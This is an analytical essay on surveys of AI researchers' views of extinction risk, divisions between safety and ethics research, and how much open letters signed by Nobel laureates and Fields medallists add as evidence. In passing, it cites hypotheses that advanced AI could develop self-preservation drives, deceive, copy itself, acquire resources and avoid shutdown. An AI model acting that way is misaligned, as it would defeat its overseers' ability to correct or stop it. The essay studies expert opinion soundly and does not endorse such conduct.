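The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70 per cent. The median, or midpoint of the ranked answers, is 5, but the mean is 16.4, and the two highest answers make up nearly three-quarters of the total. The real answers were about as spread out as these. A journalist could truthfully write either that the typical researcher sees a one in twenty chance of disaster or that researchers on average see a chance of about one in six.

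All the participants also assigned probabilities to five possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad, of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, and more than half of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one. Most researchers in the sample therefore don't fit the labels newspapers use for the sides in the public debate.

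### What a change of wording can do

Grace and colleagues tried three versions of the extinction question on different people.

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave higher estimates. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that a specific story is easier to imagine than a general category, which makes it seem more probable.

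Changing the answer format can matter far more. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes a 2023 study by the institute in which people who answered in percentages gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100. When people answered in the form "1 in X" and were shown the odds of some other events as examples, the median was roughly one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Those respondents were college graduates. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' quantitative training might protect them from such a large effect, but nobody has tested this on the researchers they surveyed. The researchers' own figure of 5 per cent is better evidence that they take extinction seriously as a possibility than of how probable they think it is.

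Some researchers object to the survey questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined an invitation to take part after reading them. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

### The 85 per cent who didn't answer

Dietterich's refusal illustrates a possible bias in such surveys. If sceptics are more likely to ignore them, the results will overstate the field's concern.

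Grace and colleagues checked whether the people who answered their survey differed from those who didn't, using public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were only 61 per cent as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely. But most of these characteristics made little difference to respondents' forecasts. The team's emails had also described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress. Only about one in ten respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people, so committed campaigners can't have made up much of the sample.

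These checks are reassuring about who answered, but they don't show what non-respondents believe. On the question about long-run effects, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. If the share among non-respondents were half as large, the figure for everyone contacted would fall to about 22 per cent, which would still be thousands of researchers.

Surveys of self-selected groups can give very different results. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the extinction question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' figure. AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys, which may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are also more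 likely to worry about it. Similarly, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a forecasting survey in which three-quarters of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance, and notes that such views are fairly common in the AI safety community.

### Has opinion moved since 2023?

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. In July 2025, Katja Grace replied to a question on an online forum that the results "should be out soon" (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). In January 2026, the AI Impacts blog listed a reanalysis of the 2023 answers and an explanation of the method, but no new survey round.

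More recent evidence points towards greater concern. In November 2026 Sandle reported, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023 Grace and colleagues had asked which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. About 35 per cent chose a slower pace, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. A majority for restraint would therefore be new, but the questions differ too much to measure the change, since a person can want frontier companies to slow down and other AI research to speed up.

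*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic who attended an AI safety event in October 2026, explains why professors used to avoid the subject. Earlier generations of AI researchers had damaged the field's reputation by promising too much, so their successors learned to stick to rigorous results and avoid speculation. There is less basis for that caution now, because it has become very hard to name a concrete task that researchers are sure AI won't manage soon. Some of the author's colleagues expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task before long, but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". Such people would give alarming answers in an anonymous survey but might never sign a statement.

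### Probability and worry are different things

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", rather than asking for probabilities. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* described the replies as "a very different story" from the idea that computer scientists are fixated on extinction. Tech Brew (2025) reported the team's complaint that a few powerful people, including company heads and self-proclaimed experts, were drowning out a wide range of views.

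Both these answers and those in the 2023 survey can be accurate, because someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction may worry more about deepfakes, which already exist. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked about eleven dangers. The spread of false information came top, with 86 per cent of respondents calling it a substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion. We can't tell from people's *main* worry how many have a second one, or from their estimates of extinction risk whether they ever think about it otherwise.

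### Field's two clusters

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly conference-paper authors, and 111 (about 10 per cent) responded. Roughly two-thirds of respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Fewer than one in ten were AI safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

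Field asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements and how well they knew eight technical terms, four from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. He took the statements from objections that researchers had raised in earlier interviews.

He found that opinions tended to fall into two groups. In one, which he calls "AI as controllable tool", people expect future systems to have no goals of their own, think we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, and consider catastrophic risks overstated. In the other, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. LeCun would be near the first end and Hinton near the second. These groups reflect correlations between answers, and many respondents held a mixture of both views.

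About 78 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the paper's own table gives 77), but 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These percentages add up to at least 120, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. These respondents may think that researchers should pay attention to a danger even though activists exaggerate it. An open letter that included only the first statement would have the support of people who also believe the second.

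The least concerned respondents also knew the least about AI safety. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It is the technical name for Hinton's point about shared subgoals. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15 per cent thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

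### Does ignorance cause calm?

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. This is plausible, since people can't be persuaded by an argument they have never heard. But people's views on risk could also determine how much they read. Someone who thinks AI is an ordinary tool has less reason to read about controlling it than someone who is frightened. The few safety researchers in the sample, who are both worried and well read, may also account for much of the link between knowing the research and worrying about risk.

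Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a weak correlation (−0.23) with the belief that risks are overstated, accounting for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Field also found that the most concerned people knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could use Field's reasoning equally well to argue that fear comes from ignorance of how the systems work.

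In an experiment within his survey, each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random. One was Stuart Russell's summary of the problem of giving AI the right goals, two were other warnings, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Participants then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the alarming passages had much the same effect as the news article.

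Clear explanations from famous experts changed fewer minds than we would expect if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle. But only 87 people reached this stage of the experiment, about 22 per passage, so it could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for knowing a field. One participant dismissed a passage because its author extrapolated "naively" from a graph, which is a disagreement rather than a gap in knowledge.

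The 2023 survey has a similar pattern and the same ambiguity. People who had thought a lot about the question gave a median probability of extinction of 9 per cent, against 5 per cent for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that thinking about the question may improve a forecast, but also that people who are already worried may think about it more. To separate these explanations, somebody would have to enrol sceptical researchers at random in a proper course on AI safety and survey them again a year later.

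### A panel that could change its mind

Unlike most surveys, which ask for an answer only once, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the others' ratings and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to whoever is most famous. Repeating the questions also removes disagreements that come from misunderstanding a definition, so those that remain are more likely to be real.

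A panel of 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over the next five years in a three-round survey in late 2025, and 214 of them (79 per cent) completed every round. Assuming organisations and governments carry on as they are, the panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was above 10 per cent for 18 of the risks. It was 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 16.6 per cent for companies and states racing each other. Assuming practical safeguards, the average estimate stayed above 10 per cent for five risks, including inequality and unemployment, environmental harm, and the concentration of power.

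These figures are far higher than the 2023 median, but "catastrophe" here includes much milder outcomes. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause. The figures are also means, which a few very worried experts can pull upwards, as they did in 2023.

The panel broadly agreed that users and the public are the most vulnerable, and that most of the responsibility lies with the developers of general-purpose AI and with governments, regulators and standards bodies. Their main concerns included both present and future harms, and false information, weapons and cyberattacks were all in the top five. They found the size of the harm much harder to judge, and many spread their estimates between moderate and catastrophic damage. Several said their ratings on the welfare of AI systems reflected confusion about the question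 more than a judgement about its importance.

The panel's agreement after three rounds calls for some caution, because a fifth of its members left before the end. If dissenters were more likely to leave, the remaining experts would seem to have converged. The panel also wasn't a random sample of AI researchers. It included people who had already worked on joint assessments of AI risk, such as Stephen Casper and Kwan Yee Ng, who both helped write the first International AI Safety Report.

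### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

In an exercise published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI and asked them to work out why. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mainly generalists with excellent forecasting records, put it at 0.12 per cent.

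The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected the answer to even a leading crux to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the two groups. Neither group had moved much towards the other by the end.

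The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would have severe effects on humanity within the next thousand years, such as a collapse in population or very low well-being, at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon and how completely things could go wrong. The exercise had 22 hand-picked participants, so it can't show how common either view is. But it does suggest that Field's short passages didn't fail just because they were short, since these participants had heard the other side's best arguments at length and still disagreed.

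### How separate are safety and ethics?

Another division, between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, shaped the replies to the pause letter. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured this division in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* by looking at who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from about 102,000 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 45 per cent of the 6,442 as purely about safety, 46 per cent as purely about ethics and just under 10 per cent as mixed.

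They then mapped the collaborations of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, and report that 83.1 per cent were between people on the same side. If authors chose partners at random, the figure would be close to half. Chains of shared co-authors also linked safety and ethics researchers less often than chance would predict. After five steps, 16.9 per cent of pairs with one researcher from each side were linked, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled.

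The divide is real, but the headline figure of 83.1 per cent exaggerates it. Roytburg and Miller class just over half of the 4,564 authors as mixed because they had used vocabulary from both safety and ethics. The headline figure matches Roytburg and Miller's separate figures for the two fields only if the calculation leaves out these mixed authors, so it covers only the specialists.

Their claim that contact depends on a few key people is weaker too. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the two fields, but shuffling the labels only lowered that figure to 53 per cent. Most co-author networks have such hubs, whatever the subject.

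Co-authorship also measures working relationships rather than beliefs. Many respondents in 2023 worried about both authoritarian surveillance and extinction, and some signatories of the pause letter told the MIT students that they shared the ethics researchers' anger about labour. Researchers seem to be divided more by career than by opinion, which would help explain why the two sides could endorse similar laws while publishing hostile letters.

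### What the signed statements imply about consensus

The mild research letter of 2015 probably represents the field's views best. Grace and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the researchers they surveyed in 2023 wanted society to give safety research more priority, as did a majority in 2022.

About 58 per cent of respondents gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. That is more than 1,500 people, over four times the number who had signed the extinction statement at its release, so the list of signatories understated how many researchers took the danger seriously. But the statement also called for preventing extinction to be a global priority. Over half of those asked called the problem of giving AI the right goals very important or among the most important in the field, yet they generally didn't think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. More than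 half also thought that people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of the research.

The BCS counter-letter's claim that AI poses no existential threat has even less support, since most researchers who answered the 2023 survey did not rule one out.

Researchers were split on slowing down when FLI called for a pause, with slightly more survey respondents hoping for faster progress than for slower. *Pacing the Frontier*, which came from industry employees, asked only for the means to slow down, a request better suited to a divided field. The surveys are a poor guide to those employees' views, though, because industry researchers were the least likely to reply in 2023.

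FLI's 2025 statement would ban superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely. No one has surveyed researchers on that exact question, but over half of them give at least a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so the condition is far from being met. The same answers also show no consensus that disaster is likely.

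## What prizes and long lists of names add to an argument

A survey gives a Nobel laureate's answer the same weight as a junior researcher's, but the organiser of an open letter usually puts the laureate's name at the top. In 2026, two groups relied heavily on prizes, one to warn about the economy and the other to complain about what AI companies were doing to mathematics.

### Sixteen Nobel laureates on the economy

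Four economists released "We Must Act Now" on 13 July 2026: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of the evaluator METR. More than 200 people had signed, including sixteen Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later the number of signatories was approaching 2,000, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported.

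The signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They mention possible large-scale job losses and possible gains in living standards. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these effects and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards complementing people, but they don't propose any particular policy.

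The laureates include Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke, all winners of the economics prize. Acemoglu and Johnson won for research on how institutions affect prosperity and have written a book about who benefits from new technology, so their work is close to the subject. Krugman won for work on trade, and Bernanke for work on banks in financial crises. Their training helps them judge how a sudden economic change would affect workers. But none of them won for forecasting AI's capabilities, and the case for acting now depends on that forecast. Most of the laureates who signed the 2025 call for red lines had also won for work outside AI.

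For the forecast, readers have to rely on the AI researchers who signed. They include both Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, according to Silicon Canals. Three months earlier, LeCun had told people to listen to economists about jobs, not AI scientists like himself.

Demis Hassabis, a laureate who does know what AI can do, did not sign the statement, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*. He shared the 2024 chemistry prize for using AI to predict the structure of proteins. Guggenheim (2026) reports in *AI & Tech Brief* that the day after the statement appeared, Hassabis wrote that AI's impact might be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution. So his absence is not evidence that he thought the statement was exaggerated.

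Two of the organisers have ties to the AI business. Korinek is on leave from his university to lead Anthropic's work on the economics of transformative AI, according to *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026). Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, which helps organisations understand how AI is changing them. Both companies could benefit if people believe a huge transformation is coming. Stanford's announcement did mention Korinek's leave at Anthropic.

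Readers also learn little about AI's effect on jobs from the laureates' agreement. A month earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had surveyed 16 leading economists. Eight expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected a net loss and three a net gain, according to Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*. All 16 could have signed the statement without changing their forecasts, because it says only that AI "could" displace workers.

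Axios attributed the broad agreement to the organisers keeping the text "tight and vague". Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist, signed but told Guggenheim that the statement was too weak because it gave governments no principle to follow. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". The signatories' sixteen prizes don't weaken Cochrane's objection, because the laureates haven't said what they would do.

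### Twenty-five medallists on mathematics

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a declaration that came out of a week of discussions among themselves. Tao (2026) regretted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that they had no time to consult more widely, but thought the matter was urgent. Three days before the declaration, according to Howlett in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations for fluid flow.

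The medallists accept that AI can now solve major mathematical problems. They argue that companies harm mathematics by treating these problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a means to understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually taught to students. Companies now rush to announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly, isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. The medallists fear that a flood of answers could "destroy fertile ground".

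A Fields Medal is good evidence that someone knows how mathematical research works, so it is highly relevant to most of the declaration, but less so where the medallists extend their argument to other professions and "the whole of society".

A prize also can't settle what mathematics is for, and Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, disagreed with the letter on that question. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he says that mathematicians differ in whether they mainly solve problems in order to understand or seek understanding in order to solve problems. He leans towards solving problems and didn't want to tell people like himself that their temperament was "wrong". He agreed that mathematics faces a crisis. He also disclosed that OpenAI had given him early and free access to models but had never paid him.

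Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, rejected the declaration more firmly. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that ideas of proof and understanding have always changed, and that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb. Nguyen works for one of the companies under criticism, but readers still have to weigh his argument against the medallists' without relying on their medals.

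Few people hold the Fields Medal, so readers can work out which medallists didn't sign, unlike with most open letters. All four winners from 2010 and all four from 2022 signed. That is strong evidence of agreement among recent medallists, though the group may not have reached some of those who didn't sign.

The medals also helped a hurried text get attention. The earlier Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics took several months of work to reconcile different points of view, according to Leiden University (2026). The medallists wrote theirs in a week, and *Le Monde* printed it in French on the day of its release. They then invited others to sign, and more than 7,000 had done so a week later.

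### What a famous name does to readers

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, measured how much a laureate's name affects how experts judge a paper. They used a finance paper that Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, wrote with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university with 42. A journal editor invited about 3,300 people to review it. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and the paper named only Smith, only Inoua or neither.

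| Author's name on the paper | Reviews | Reviewers who advised rejection | Reviewers who advised acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper's conclusions as better supported by the data, even though all the reviewers were judging the same paper. They had some reason to use the name as a clue, because a laureate's papers may be better on average than a beginner's. The reviewers were specialists who could read the full argument. Someone reading a four-sentence statement in a newspaper has far less to go on, so a prize might affect that reader even more. The experiment involved a single paper by a laureate writing within his own field, so it can't show how readers treat a laureate who writes about something else.

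Endorsing a cause can also lower trust in a prestigious institution. *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment on 4,260 American adults in the summer of 2021. Some read that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and the rest read about its new visual design. The endorsement lowered Donald Trump supporters' trust in *Nature* as an informed source by 0.85 standard deviations, a very large effect, and raised Biden supporters' trust by only 0.11.

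Zhang then offered everyone articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. Of the Trump supporters who hadn't heard about the endorsement, 37.1 per cent asked for the article from *Nature*, compared with 22.9 per cent of those who had. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, though by much less. The endorsement had no detectable effect on either side's opinion of the candidates.

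Endorsing a candidate is more partisan than signing a warning about AI, and Zhang notes earlier research in which scientists who argued for particular policies, even on climate change, didn't necessarily lose credibility. But some laureates have both endorsed a candidate and signed a warning about AI. In June 2024, 16 winners of the economics prize warned that a second Trump term would damage the American economy (Akerlof, Deaton and colleagues, 2024). Later that year, 23 laureates, including Acemoglu and Akerlof, praised Kamala Harris's economic policies. Acemoglu, Johnson and Stiglitz signed the Harris letter and "We Must Act Now". A Trump supporter who remembers the Harris letter may trust "We Must Act Now" less, although Zhang tested a journal's endorsement, not an individual scientist's.

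Neither experiment involved AI. Severin Field gave researchers warnings about AI to read, but he compared different passages, not the same passage under different names. In its 2023 poll on a six-month pause, YouGov told everyone that more than 1,000 technology leaders supported the pause, so there was no comparison group. A direct test would show four groups the same AI statement with no names, with laureates from a relevant field, with laureates from an unrelated field, or with thousands of unknown signatories. The differences between the groups' responses would show what the names contributed.

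### When another expert adds nothing

"Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, considers how much a long list of names should persuade someone who can't judge the arguments. The side of a dispute with more experts isn't necessarily more credible. Goldman asks readers to imagine a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. They will endorse any claim he endorses, true or false, so their agreement is no extra evidence that he is right, however many of them there are.

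Suppose an expert endorses 80 per cent of true claims and 40 per cent of false ones. For a reader who starts with even odds, the expert's endorsement makes a claim twice as likely to be true as false, a probability of 67 per cent. If a second expert with the same skill judges the claim separately and endorses it, the odds double again to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If the other signatories always copy the first expert, the odds stay at 2 to 1, even with a thousand of them.

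Goldman held that another expert's endorsement adds evidence even if that expert isn't completely independent of the first, as long as they would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. For example, a colleague might follow the first expert 90 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 60 per cent of the time when it is false. If the odds that the claim is true were 2 to 1, that colleague's endorsement would raise them to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75 per cent.

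Some of the people Brynjolfsson's group approached showed that they made up their own minds. Acemoglu wrote that he couldn't have signed the first version and that he helped revise it, in a passage that the economics writer Noah Smith quotes in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*. Andrew McAfee, who founded Workhelix with Brynjolfsson and calls him a great friend, declined to sign. In geekway's *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, McAfee rewrote the text to put the benefits first and remove the word "steer". Because people like these were willing to refuse, the signatures of others in the same position carry more weight.

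Organizers usually ask famous people to sign first. If later invitees sign because they trust the famous signers' judgement, their signatures add little evidence. But someone who waits for others to sign may have reached their conclusion on their own years earlier, so a late signature can still reflect independent judgement.

### Why 100 signatures may be worth five opinions

Statisticians have a formula for how quickly extra opinions lose their value. Suppose n experts each estimate the same quantity, such as the number of jobs AI will eliminate by 2036. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m fully independent experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

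m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 signatories and a correlation of 0.2, the bottom of the fraction is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the effective number is 100 / 20.8, or about 4.8. Together, the hundred people are about as accurate as five people whose errors are unrelated, because averaging cancels only the mistakes that people don't share. As the list grows, the effective number rises toward a limit of 1/r, which is 5 here.

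Applying the formula to the three sizes of "We Must Act Now" shows how little the later growth could add.

| Correlation | 16 laureates | 200 signatories | 2,000 signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 9.1 | 18.3 | 19.8 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The value of 0.2 is only an illustration. To estimate the real correlation, someone would need to check how often the signatories made the same mistakes in past forecasts on questions whose answers are now known. The correlation is unlikely to be zero, because AI experts read the same papers, try the same models and often work together.

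The formula also assumes that everyone is equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. Neither is likely. An economist who has studied automation for decades should count for more than one who hasn't, and two colleagues at Stanford probably share more mistakes than an economist and a computer scientist do. If a list has two groups of 100, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group and none between them, its effective number is about 9.6, twice that of either group alone. Adding people from a second profession can therefore help much more than adding names from the first, if they know something about the question.

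Signatures also fit the formula badly because signatories don't give estimates. They all agree to the same sentence, and the people who would have refused don't appear. In a field of 2,000 researchers, an organiser could find 200 signatories for a view that 90 per cent of the field rejects. The formula would give those 200 an effective number of almost 5 at a correlation of 0.2, but a reader who also knew about the other 1,800 would draw the opposite conclusion. Readers who don't know how many people declined should treat even the lower numbers in the table as generous.

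### Signatures that cost something

A list of names can be worth publishing even if it adds little evidence. A legislator who wants to know whether AI will destroy jobs should care about the effective number of independent opinions on the list, but one who wants to know how many economists would publicly defend a new law should care about the actual number, including any who signed because others did.

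Signing can also show that people mean what they say, if they take a risk by doing it. The 37 employees who supported SB 1047 while their companies opposed it risked their careers. Famous professors with permanent jobs risk much less, but Smith refused to sign "We Must Act Now" because he expected people to associate him with whatever policies the organisers proposed next. Signing can disappoint allies too. The economist David Henderson wrote that he was "somewhat disappointed" to see Tyler Cowen's name on the list, and more disappointed to see Alex Tabarrok's, whom he considers more favourable to free markets.

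Refusing to sign can be difficult, which weakens this argument. McAfee had to turn down a close friend and felt he should explain himself in public. For someone in his position, signing a vague statement may be easier than saying no, and the signature then shows friendship as much as conviction. In any case, a willingness to make sacrifices shows that signers are sincere, but they can still be wrong.

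A signature is most informative when readers would have expected the person to refuse. Acemoglu had long doubted that AI would do much for productivity. He told Guggenheim that the progress of AI agents around the end of 2025 had surprised him, and that AI could do 10 per cent of jobs within ten years. He still thought Dario Amodei was unrealistic to predict that AI would do 40 or 50 per cent of entry-level jobs within a couple of years. Terence Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months before he signed the medallists' declaration.

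Cowen is a less certain case. In *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong* (2023), he suggested that the extinction statement was a publicity stunt that might backfire. But he objected to the word "extinction", which "We Must Act Now" doesn't contain, so he may have signed in 2026 without changing his mind. Readers can learn much more from Acemoglu's explanation than from Cowen's signature alone.

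Publishing a list can also bring private concern into the open. Brynjolfsson told the *New York Times* that there had been "a notable change in the profession", and a list that includes former sceptics lets other economists see that change. A younger economist who wants to study the effects of very powerful AI can now point to sixteen laureates who consider the subject urgent. Being able to do so may be useful even if all sixteen formed their opinion from the same few papers.

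Something similar seems to have happened in mathematics. In the week of the medallists' declaration, a group of mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics, which they had been preparing since before OpenAI's Navier-Stokes announcement. Naomi Sweeting of MIT told Howlett that "sentiment has been building for a while" against the relationship between mathematicians and AI companies. So at least some of the 7,000 people who signed within a week were probably expressing discontent they already felt, and not simply following the medallists.
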